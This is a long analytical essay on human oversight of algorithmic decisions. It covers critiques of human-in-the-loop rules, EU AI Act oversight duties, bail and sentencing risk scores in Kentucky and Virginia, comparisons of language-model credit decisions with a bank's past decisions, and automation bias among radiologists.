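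| What the document calls for | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | Any nominal human involvement is enough to escape them |
| Human discretion over the decision | 14 | People often override the algorithm in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No document defines it, and its usual ingredients either do not help or are very hard to achieve |

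The ingredients in the last row are authority to disagree, an understanding of how the algorithm works, and attention to all relevant information. Green argues that many reviewers already have this authority and use it badly, that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that training does not eliminate the tendency to defer to a machine.

Green's evidence includes police in London, who thought that a live facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly departed from algorithmic advice, but often to detain defendants whom the tool had recommended for release. Green also reports that staff who screened calls about child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors, so reviewers do not always fail. Still, the evidence supports his conclusion that governments should presume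 oversight to be ineffective until somebody has shown that it works in the setting concerned.

Green also argues that oversight rules can do harm by providing "a false sense of security". Suppose a government wants to use a tool that critics consider inaccurate or unfair. The rules allow it as long as a person makes the final decision, so the objections lose their force even though the tool is no better than before. If the reviewer then misses the tool's errors, the people affected have gained no protection, and the reviewer takes the blame instead of those who chose the tool.

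Green's main example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this reasoning. The score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use it if it may not change any. But if it does change some, the judge's discretion is no guarantee against its errors.

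Showing that oversight rules legitimise bad tools is harder than showing that reviewers miss errors. Green shows agencies and courts defending algorithms by pointing to human discretion. The Austrian employment service, for example, praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but called it a mere "second opinion" when criticised. Such statements show how officials use this argument, but not that the agencies would have given up their tools without it.

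Green does not want to abolish review and let the algorithms run alone. He proposes that an agency must justify an algorithm before using it, in two stages. It first writes a report on whether the algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Some uses would be forbidden outright; Green mentions facial recognition and predictive policing as candidates. For the others, the answer depends on how much individual discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in tests:

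- If the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone.
- If it needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most of the work.
- In the mixed cases people should decide alone by default, unless experiments show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

The report must also contain evidence that the planned form of oversight works. Green would have developers experiment first with lay people, because that is quick and cheap, and then with the practitioners who will use the algorithm. The agency would adopt the algorithm only if these tests suggested that decisions would improve and that people could do the checking expected of them, and it would keep monitoring both afterwards. In the second stage, the agency would publish the report, and the public or an elected body would approve or reject the plan. Cambridge,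 Massachusetts, has had a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments must report on what they intend to use, and the city council decides after a public meeting.

One difficulty is that this puts the burden of proof only on the new arrangement. Officials who decide without an algorithm also make mistakes, and Green cites research in which algorithms predicted more accurately and fairly than public servants did. Delaying an algorithm for a year to gather evidence could therefore lead to worse decisions during that year. His experiments would show how much harm the delay does only if they also measured how well officials decide unaided.

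### Dignity and contestability

A more basic objection is that accuracy is not the only reason to have a reviewer. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) draws on work by Crootof and colleagues, who point out that people in such a system may correct errors, but may also justify a decision, answer for it, or slow the process down. A woman who has lost her housing benefit may want to explain her circumstances to somebody who can understand them, give her reasons and change the outcome. She could reasonably value this even if reviewers and algorithm together made as many mistakes as the algorithm alone.

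Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, also looks at the process from the perspective of someone who wants to contest a decision. That person has to know that an AI system influenced the decision, understand enough to challenge the system's part in it, and have somewhere effective to take the challenge. A reviewer can make all of this easier.

Green does not dismiss these values. He cites the argument that justice in individual cases requires human judgement, and studies in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. His scheme never leaves decisions mainly to an algorithm when they need much discretion. But he disputes that having a person review an algorithm's decisions is enough to secure these values. A right to human review after the event, for instance, depends on a request from someone who has already been harmed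 and may not know that the right exists.

The objection justifies having reviewers, but it does not excuse an organisation from testing them. In the example of the 1,000 loan applications, the officers and the model together made 30 more wrong decisions than the model would have made alone. A bank might accept 30 extra errors so that every applicant has a person to talk to, but it can make that choice only if it knows the number.

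The bank should also check that applicants get the hearing it is paying for, which they don't if an officer approves every recommendation. It can include files in which an applicant's explanation ought to change the outcome, and count how often it does. It can also record how many people who contest a decision receive reasons and an answer in time to matter. Dignity is harder to measure, and some people would say that a person is owed a human decision whatever the figures are. An organisation that takes this view has a reason to keep its reviewers even if they add no accuracy, but it would then have no grounds for telling the public that they protect anyone from the algorithm's errors.

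### What the rules require

Do current rules require evidence about the reviewer and the algorithm together? The most detailed general law on the subject is the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including those used in recruitment, assessing creditworthiness and the administration of justice. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidance focuses on the system's actual influence on employment decisions, and a formal human decision at the end will not necessarily keep a system out of the high-risk class.

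The Act's rule on human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it. These are conditions for good review, and several address mistaken assumptions on the EDPS's list. But Article 14 does not require anyone to show how often overseers catch wrong outputs, or whether final decisions are better than those of the person or the system alone. A provider could supply a clear screen, a warning about over-reliance and an override button without knowing whether overseers use the button in the right cases.

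The article is strictest about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border control. Even this provision doesn't set a required level of accuracy. The second check adds little if both people find the same false match convincing.

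Article 14 of the EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider of a system and the organisation that uses it. The provider identifies the oversight measures and either builds them into the system or leaves them for the organisation to implement. The organisation appoints the overseers under Article 26. Article 15 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act therefore requires an accuracy figure for the algorithm alone, but not for the algorithm and its overseers together. The word "effectively" in Article 14 could be read as implying a test with people, and technical standards may yet say so, but the text leaves that open.

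None of these duties applies yet. They were to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2026, Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) still gave these dates and stressed that a further delay in the standards would not change them.

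Systems already on the market before December 2027 come under the Act only if their design changes significantly after that date, though a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities. A private bank that installs a scoring model before then could therefore run it for years without meeting Article 14. The Digital Omnibus also softened the duty to train staff. Organisations must support their employees' understanding of AI but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

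In the United States, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes somewhat closer to joint measurement, but it is voluntary. It calls on organisations to define, assess and document their processes for human oversight, and to measure performance under conditions similar to actual use. It also suggests that data on how often and why people overrule a system may be useful. Taking these recommendations seriously could lead an organisation to fully test how people and the system perform together, but because the framework prescribes no comparison with a baseline and no minimum result, an organisation could also assess its oversight by checking only that a written procedure exists.

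American medical device regulation has the longest history of testing products with their users. The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, recommends that manufacturers watch at least 15 people from each distinct user group perform the tasks in which a mistake could cause serious harm, under realistic conditions. This works well for finding design faults. If a confusing display misleads one user in ten, there is a 79% chance that it will mislead at least one of the 15. But 15 users are far too few to estimate how often doctors accept a wrong recommendation, unless each user judges many cases.

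However, the FDA does require evidence of joint performance for some software that helps doctors read medical images. Under its regulation on medical image analysers, which mark suspicious areas on a scan, manufacturers must show that the device improves readers' performance. They usually do so by having the same readers judge the cases with and without the software. This doesn't contradict Green, whose survey covered policies on human oversight of government algorithms. But it answers the complaint that such tests are too slow and expensive to demand, at least where an error can be fatal and the manufacturer stands to earn enough to pay for them. The regulation requires only that readers do better with the software than without it, so a device could pass even if it performs better alone than with a reader.

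In a report of 14 September 2026, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote, as Crick quotes it, that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that the system's output has not simply shaped. Crick adds that they need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. An inspector could check most of these conditions from job descriptions and procedures, but only a comparison with a reviewer's unaided judgement can show whether the output has shaped her view.

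The committee also recommended an AI bill, an independent oversight body, and official approval of high-risk systems before use. A regulator with that approval power could require tests of the person and algorithm together, much as Green proposes. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* notes that the government's deadline to respond to the recommendations has passed without any commitments.

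### Why staff impressions are not enough

Because tests with people are expensive, an organisation may instead ask its staff whether the algorithm helps, but their answer can be badly wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced software developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for years, and a random draw decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. They expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed that the tools had cut it by 20%. The tasks with AI actually took them 19% longer.

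The developers were skilled and had just done the work, but they misjudged AI's effect on their speed because they had nothing to compare it with. Each knew roughly how long a task had taken with AI, but nobody could know how long the same task would have taken without it. Similarly, a loan officer remembers the applications she decided with the score in front of her, but cannot know what she would have decided without it. She may also wait years to learn whether a loan was repaid. Outside experts in economics and machine learning did no better than the developers in METR's trial, predicting that AI would save close to 40% of the time.

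The trial measured the speed, not the decision quality, of a small group working on code they knew unusually well, so it can't be used to judge whether a bank's officers decide better with a score. It is still relevant because it shows that people can be wrong about the direction of an effect on their own work, as well as its size.

The 19% itself is out of date. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, and reported in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that the estimates had turned around:

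| Developers | Change in working time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, developers from the first trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, newly recruited developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both newer intervals are consistent with no change. METR still thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, because its method had begun to miss the people and tasks that gained the most. Some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

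An organisation that postpones its own test can run into the same problem. Once staff depend on an algorithm, few may be willing to work without it, and the unaided decisions of those who have lost practice no longer show how well they decided before it was introduced.

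## When the algorithm and the reviewer pursue different goals

A bank that measures joint performance may find that its officers keep overriding recommendations that were correct by the bank's own standard. Some of these overrides are mistakes. Others come from officers who have judged the risk correctly and want a different result, and training them to judge risk better would not change those decisions. Three mismatches can lead to overrides of this kind:

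- The algorithm may predict a stand-in for what the organisation wants. A bank wants profitable customers, but its model predicts defaults because defaults are on file. A customer who repays a small loan and later takes out a mortgage is worth more than this prediction can show.
- The algorithm and the reviewer may predict the same thing but weigh the two kinds of error differently. The bank may have set its limit mainly to avoid defaults, while the officer minds more about turning away people who would have repaid.
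- The reviewer may have aims of her own, such as avoiding blame or earning a bonus that her managers have set.

### How the costs of errors set the cut-off

Suppose a welfare office uses a score to decide which claims to investigate. Investigating an honest claimant is a false alarm, and leaving a fraudulent claim alone is a miss. If correct decisions cost nothing and a claim has a probability *p* of being fraudulent, investigating it costs (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm) on average, and leaving it alone costs *p* × C(miss). The office should investigate when

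*p* × C(miss) > (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm),

which is the same as

*p* > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss)).

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/5, or 0.2. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5. The 10% limit in the first loan example implies that the bank treats a default as nine times as costly as refusing somebody who would have repaid, whether or not anyone there chose that ratio.

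Now suppose the office uses a cut-off of 0.2, but its reviewer considers both errors equally serious. She agrees with the recommendation below 0.2 and above 0.5, and overrides every recommendation to investigate in between. Take 100 claims from this band with an average probability of 30%:

| | Errors | Cost by the office's weights | Cost by the reviewer's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate all 100 | 70 false alarms | 70 | 70 |
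| Investigate none | 30 misses | 120 | 30 |

The reviewer has judged the probabilities correctly but disagrees with the office about values. The office's manager sees 30 missed frauds and wrongly concludes that she is careless. She even does better on a simple count of correct decisions, with 70 right instead of 30, because that count gives both errors equal weight. The office therefore has to decide how much weight to give each error before it can tell whether her overrides do any harm.

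The formula can also be used to infer a reviewer's weights from the probability at which she starts to act. If that probability is *t*, she behaves as if a miss were (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false alarm. This inference is sound only if the score's probabilities are accurate and she can see them, and many tools show only a label such as "moderate risk". A reviewer who accepts the organisation's weights could still apply the wrong cut-off because she doesn't know what probability the label stands for.

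### Bail decisions in Kentucky

American judges decide soon after an arrest whether the defendant can go home until trial or must first post bail. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a change in Kentucky law to separate the effect of an algorithm's recommendation from the effect of its prediction.

Kentucky predicted whether defendants would be rearrested or fail to appear in court by adding up points for 12 questions. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points, for example, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added two. Scores up to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. An official told the judge the level over the phone, and the judge decided within minutes. The scoring stayed the same after 8 June 2011, but from that date a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk.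 It made no recommendation for the rest. Judges could override the recommendation with a few words, such as "flight risk".

Before the law took effect, 90% of cases scored low or moderate, but judges released only 32% of defendants without money bail. The state would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4 to keep releases at that level, but it chose scores below 14. Both cut-offs use the same ranking of defendants, so a more accurate score could not have settled the disagreement.

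Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points more among low- and moderate-risk cases than among high-risk cases, an increase of about half over their initial rate of 31%. The gap in release rates between defendants just below and just above the cut-off widened from 6.5 to 12.7 percentage points. This 6.2-point increase is about 40% of the release rate at a score of 14.

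The law also required judges to hear the risk level, where before this had been optional, so part of the change could have come from judges hearing it for the first time. Albright estimated that judges had already used the level in about 80% of cases, and put the effect of the recommendation itself at 30% to 40% for cases near the cut-off.

Why would a recommendation influence judges who already knew the risk level? Albright's explanation is blame. As McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out, a mistake is visible only if the judge is lenient and something bad happens. Selective labels hide the mistakes of a harsh judge, so they affect her incentives as well as the data. In Albright's model a judge sets money bail if

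Pr(misconduct) / Pr(detention) > C(detention) / C(misconduct).

Here Pr(misconduct) is the chance that the defendant will offend or fail to appear if the judge is lenient, and Pr(detention) is the chance that he will stay in jail if she sets money bail. The costs are the damage she expects to her reputation. Suppose half of the defendants cannot pay, and she expects misconduct to damage her reputation nine times as much as a detention. She will then set money bail whenever the risk of misconduct exceeds 0.5 × 1/9, or 5.6%. If sharing the blame with the legislature halves the damage from misconduct, her threshold doubles to 11%.

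The results fit this account but do not prove it, since court records do not show what judges were thinking. Some judges may have changed their view of the right decision once the legislature stated its own, and Albright cites a theoretical model by McLaughlin and Spiess in which recommendations change preferences directly. The conflict also persisted after the law, with judges demanding money or ordering detention in about half of the cases where release was recommended.

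### Sentencing in Virginia

In Virginia the disagreement was mainly about the stand-in. The state wanted to divert 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison to free up space for violent ones. From July 2002 its courts used a score to predict whether an offender would be convicted of another felony within three years. The score applied to people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud who had no violent convictions and whose sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. If the score was low enough, the judge saw a ticked box on the front sheet labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment".

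Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, first tested whether the risk score influenced judges. They compared offenders just below the cut-off, who were recommended for diversion, with those just above it, who were almost equally risky but not recommended. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The judges therefore used the score, but they diverted fewer than half of the offenders recommended for diversion.

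Stevenson and Doleac then compared eligible and ineligible offenders before and after July 2002. The score changed neither the incarceration rate nor the average sentence, because judges became harsher towards high-risk offenders and more lenient towards low-risk ones. This change should have reduced reoffending if it put the riskier people in prison, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time.

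Much of the explanation lies in how judges treat age. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the score. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. They and the score therefore used the same fact in opposite directions. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation:

| Effect of the score on young offenders, relative to older ones | What happened | If judges had always complied |
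|---|---|---|
| Probability of jail or prison | 4 points higher | 15 points higher |
| Length of sentence | 12% longer | 53% longer |

An analyst who looked only at reoffending would count leniency towards a 19-year-old as a prediction error. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier research overestimated judges' errors in this way. One such study suggested that letting an algorithm decide who stays in jail before trial could cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people. If judges knowingly accept some of the extra risk, an organisation cannot expect to achieve all of that reduction by giving them a better prediction.

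Reoffending may have failed to fall for other reasons. One is that the score was a weak predictor. Even under ideal conditions, such predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, although the score did separate many high-risk offenders from low-risk ones. It is unclear how much of what the score showed was already known to the judges. Stevenson and Doleac also found that prison reduced reoffending among high-risk offenders for up to seven years, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that prison made them more likely to reoffend.

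Some judges also did not understand the tool they were overriding. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) cites a survey in which 29% of Virginia's judges were "very familiar" with the tool and 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar. A judge who does not know that an offender's high score comes from his youth may take the score as a sign of bad character, and so punish him for being young when she would otherwise count his youth in his favour.

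A consistent pattern of overrides is not always defensible. Judges were more likely to be lenient towards white offenders with high scores than towards black offenders with the same scores. There was no evidence that the tool widened racial disparities statewide, but disparities grew in the courts that responded to it most. An average over all courts can hide such differences. Interview studies reviewed in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) consistently found that court staff had mixed opinions of risk scores and that some used them more than others.

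A separate score for sex offenders produced the opposite of what the state wanted. Higher scores raised the upper limit of the recommended sentence by 50% to 300%, and no score lowered it. Yet once judges had the score, they sent fewer sex offenders to prison, and for shorter terms. Stevenson and Doleac hypothesise that a low score may have protected lenient judges from political attack, which is close to Albright's explanation for Kentucky.

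In the journal version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe the judges' departures as systematic and "suggestive of alternative objectives". Full compliance with the algorithm would have meant less incarceration but longer sentences for young people, so whether it would have been better depends on the state's priorities. Prosecutors were reviewers too. Most convictions followed guilty pleas, in which prosecutors often helped to settle the sentence, so a test with judges alone would have missed part of the process.

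### Choosing an algorithm that others can overrule

Virginia's legislature chose the policy and the state's judges decided the cases. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) models this division with two people. The strategic decision-maker introduces the algorithm to achieve long-term goals, and the practical decision-maker is the reviewer. The paper's example is an employment service that predicts people's chances of finding work and recommends who should get training.

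The strategic decision-maker scores each available algorithm A by

F(A) = g(A) + *w*₁ρ₁(A) + *w*₂ρ₂(A) + …

In this formula, g is the main objective, such as getting people into work. Each ρ is a statistic about society, such as the change in unemployment among women, and each *w* is the importance the strategic decision-maker attaches to it. The result depends on what the reviewers do, and they may rely on facts the algorithm lacks or on their own prejudices.

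If reviewers can override without limit, the strategic decision-maker has no control over which goals the process serves. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that even when overrides are limited, a strategic decision-maker who ignores the reviewers when choosing an algorithm can choose the wrong one. Suppose tool A would get 620 of 1,000 people into work and tool B would get 600 if advisers followed every recommendation. The advisers may change up to 50 recommendations. If the worst changes would reduce the number of people in work by 50 under A but only 20 under B, at least 570 people would find work with A and at least 580 with B. B is therefore the safer choice, even though A does better in a test without advisers.

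Tschiatschek and colleagues propose, as one option, choosing the algorithm whose worst-case performance is best. This is very cautious because it assumes that reviewers will do as much damage as they can, when most are trying to help. An organisation could instead estimate joint performance from an observed sample of overrides.

Reviewers can also fail because they do not know what the strategic decision-maker wants. An adviser who could perfectly predict who would find work after training might offer it to those with the best prospects, even though the service wanted to encourage a particular group to gain qualifications. If advisers in different regions serve different groups, they would also have to coordinate their choices. A clear statement of the goals might help with both problems, but better predictions would not.

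### When different preferences help

Different preferences do not always make the result worse. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, study an algorithm that shortlists options for a person to choose from. They assume that the person has a true order of preference but sometimes misjudges it. They call the preferences "misaligned" when the algorithm's true order differs from the person's, which can happen without any fault in the pairing.

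In their example, Alice prefers route 1 to route 2 and route 2 to route 3, and only route 1 has any value to her. She mistakes route 2 for the best route 10% of the time. An algorithm that ranked the routes as she does would show her routes 1 and 2, and she would choose wrongly 10% of the time. A misaligned algorithm that ranks route 3 above route 2 would show her routes 1 and 3. She never confuses these two, so she would always choose route 1.

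Song and colleagues prove that, in their model, a person can gain more from an algorithm that makes different mistakes from hers than from one that shares her preferences. This depends on the algorithm's mistakes doing little harm. If the algorithm had left out route 1, Alice could not have chosen that route. When one algorithm serves many people with different preferences, the version that gives them the greatest total benefit never randomises its choices. In some populations, however, only a partly random algorithm leaves every type of person better off than she would be deciding alone.

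The model applies more naturally to a recruiter's shortlist than to a single recommendation to grant or refuse a loan. It measures success by the person's own preferences. If a recruiter favours graduates of her old university, a tool that helps her find them counts as a success, even though her employer is worse off. The proofs rest on particular assumptions about how people misjudge their preferences. Simulations suggest that the results hold more widely, but Song and colleagues did not test the results on people at work.

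### Comparing a language model with an organisation's past decisions

When the algorithm is a language model, it may have no cut-off or weights that anyone chose. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, estimate the weights from the model's decisions. They fit one regression to the organisation's past decisions and another to the model's decisions on the same cases, each predicting the decision from the facts of the case. The weights in each regression show how strongly each fact counts for or against approval. The cosine similarity between the two lists of weights is 1 if they have the same pattern, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

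The method comes from psychology, where researchers have used it for decades to study expert judgement. An organisation could use it to compare a reviewer's decisions with its algorithm's recommendations. For instance, a regression on the decisions of Virginia's judges should show that they weighed youth in the opposite direction to the score.

Weller and Barkett applied it to a well-known set of 1,000 German consumer credit cases, each described by 20 facts such as loan length and the applicant's job. They compared five language models with the bank on 600 of the cases, half labelled good risks and half bad. The models had hardly anything in common with the bank, with similarities ranging from −0.25 to 0.06. They agreed with its labels in 44% to 54% of cases, while the regression on the bank's own decisions reached 71.5%.

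DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%, but their accuracy was similar, at 52.5% and 48.3%. With equal numbers of good and bad risks, a model can score about 50% by refusing nearly everyone. A bank that looked only at accuracy would have rated the two models about equal, even though using DeepSeek-v3.2 would have ended most of its lending.

The bank gave weight to sex and marital status (0.16) and to being a foreign worker (0.13), about as much as to housing or length of employment. Weller and Barkett then told the models how the bank had weighted each fact. The models' average weight on the applicant's current account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, and their average weight on the length of the loan rose from 0.06 to 0.18. But the weight on foreign-worker status fell in four models and stayed the same in the fifth, and the weight on sex and marital status hardly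 changed. Overall similarity still did not exceed 0.21.

The models may have resisted discrimination because of their training, or they may have been unable to adopt the bank's policy for other reasons. Weller and Barkett cannot tell which, though near-chance accuracy suggests that the task was simply hard for the models. The models' explanations would not have settled the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, but its decisions showed much less reliance on it.

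Weller and Barkett warn that high similarity is not always good, because a model that matched the bank perfectly might be reproducing discrimination against women or foreigners. They recommend using the method to audit the bank's policy before anyone copies it. Their second set of cases consists of European Court of Human Rights decisions on fair trials. There they consider the court a legitimate target, and models whose weights were closer to the court's also predicted its decisions better.

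The method covers only coded facts and cannot detect most interactions between them. It also requires labels that record what the organisation decided. If "good" and "bad" record whether borrowers repaid, the regression shows which borrowers defaulted, not how the officers judged them. A bank that repeats the analysis should first check what its labels record.

### Telling a conflict of goals from a mistake

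The welfare office can start with where the overrides occur. Suppose the algorithm recommends investigating 1,000 claims, of which 300 have a probability between 0.2 and 0.5 and 700 a higher one. Two reviewers each override 290 recommendations:

| | Overrides between 0.2 and 0.5 | Overrides above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 280 of 300 | 10 of 700 |
| Reviewer B | 87 of 300 | 203 of 700 |

Reviewers A and B have the same override rate. Reviewer A almost certainly uses her own cut-off, near 0.5. Reviewer B overrides 29% of recommendations whatever the probability, which suggests that she is careless or does not understand the score. A reviewer who knows relevant facts that the algorithm lacks will also override more often near the office's cut-off, where weaker evidence is enough to change the right decision, but she would not override nearly every case in the band.

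The office can test this by asking reviewers to estimate the probability of fraud before they decide. If A's estimates match the score and she still declines to investigate, she disagrees about the costs. If her estimates are much lower, either she has information that the score leaves out or she is wrong, and fully investigating a sample of claims can show which. The office can also change the recommended cut-off without changing the score, as Kentucky did. Reviewers who then decide differently are responding to the recommendation.

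Overrides that fall mainly on one group of people are harder to interpret. Loan officers who often override the model to grant loans to parents returning from leave may have noticed that it underestimates how likely this group is to repay. The bank can check this by tracking whether these borrowers repay. It cannot check overrides that refuse a loan in the same way, because it never learns whether those applicants would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels.

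If the group repays no better than the model predicted, the officers are either mistaken or applying a value of their own, and the bank should ask them which. If they are applying a value, the bank has to decide whether it would state that value openly as a rule. Virginia could announce that its courts treat youth as a reason for leniency, but no court could announce that it is more lenient towards white offenders. A value the organisation is willing to state belongs in the cut-off or the written policy, so that it applies to every case regardless of who reviews it.

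## When reviewers accept wrong recommendations

A reviewer can share the organisation's goals and still approve a recommendation she would have rejected if she had judged the case alone. Suppose the bank's software confuses two people with the same name and adds a stranger's missed payments to an applicant's file. The model estimates a 25% risk of default and recommends refusal. The loan officer is competent and wants what the bank wants, yet she refuses the loan even though she has the applicant's bank statements, which show that he has never missed a payment.

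### From a wrong score to a wrong decision

A loan reviewer sees the model's score as soon as she opens the file, before she has formed her own view. She then asks whether she has any reason to disagree with the model, rather than whether the bank should lend to the applicant.

The score then influences where she looks. A recommendation to refuse leads her to the missed payments, which seem to justify it, and she may never open the bank statements. Eye-tracking cameras have recorded such shifts of attention in radiology. *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes 12 radiologists who read mammograms from 150 women. With AI support, they spent more time on regions that contained real lesions, and their accuracy improved. The same shift would do harm if the AI led them to the wrong region.

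Once the officer has found an apparent reason to refuse, further checking seems less necessary. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) reports why trainee radiologists revised their first reading of a mammogram after seeing an AI's output. Some of those who changed their assessment said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted it more than themselves. Those who changed only their confidence mostly cited trust in the AI, so they may have felt surer without looking again.

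Finally, rejecting the score takes more work than accepting it. The officer can refuse the loan with one click, but to grant it she has to notice the discrepancy, call the credit agency and write a justification. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) suggests that the effort of checking may explain why AI helps doctors more with some tasks than with others. A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, but a doctor checking a proposed diagnosis for a complicated patient has to do much the same reasoning as she would without it. No trial in the review tested this explanation.

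### When no warning comes

An algorithm can also mislead a reviewer by failing to raise a warning. When someone fails to act because no warning came, researchers call it an error of omission. Acting on wrong advice is an error of commission. A welfare reviewer can catch a fraudulent claim that the algorithm missed only if she keeps checking unflagged claims, and Bainbridge thought people could not sustain that kind of monitoring.

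*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error with ten experienced readers from the British breast screening programme. The readers judged 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy women whom it wrongly marked.

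| Cases | Measure (median where stated) | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI missed | Cancers that readers caught (median) | 71% | 39% |
| Healthy women the AI marked | Women whom readers correctly cleared | 21% | 39% |

The missing marks seem to have done more harm than the false ones. Readers cleared more of the wrongly marked women with AI than without it, perhaps because each mark came with a suspicion score. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the AI marked three areas, with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it without AI, but only two did with AI, possibly because the low scores reassured the others.

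All the readers used the AI in the second round, so both results would also follow if they had become less inclined to recall women by then, with or without the AI. The eye-tracking data only modestly support an effect of the AI. On the cancers it missed, readers' gaze settled 0.44 times per second with the AI and 0.47 times without it.

The researchers recommend setting such systems to miss fewer cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. But readers took longer on cases with more marks, spending 25 seconds on a case with none and 34 seconds on one with four or more.

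The same reasoning applies to the welfare office, which considered a missed fraud four times as bad as a false alarm and so investigated claims with a fraud probability above 0.2. Suppose its reviewers correct half of the false alarms, none of the misses, and never reject a correct flag. A false alarm then does half as much harm on average, so the best cut-off falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 4), or about 0.11, ignoring the reviewers' time.

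### Planted errors in mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues ran an early controlled experiment on how experts respond to wrong advice. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps determine the next step in the patient's care. The radiologists saw a suggested category for every mammogram, which appeared to come from an AI system but was simulated by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

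| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the group sizes and reports that the most experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice. That group had only five readers, but their advantage over the inexperienced readers is too large to dismiss as chance. The 95% confidence intervals for accuracy under wrong advice are about 34% to 57% for the most experienced and 10% to 29% for the inexperienced.

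The fall from 80% to 20% combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. Dratsch and colleagues reported no readings without a suggestion, so these figures do not show how large the harm was. The radiologists might have misread some of the 12 mammograms unaided, just as the loan officers in the earlier example would have wrongly decided a third of the cases the model got wrong, even without its advice.

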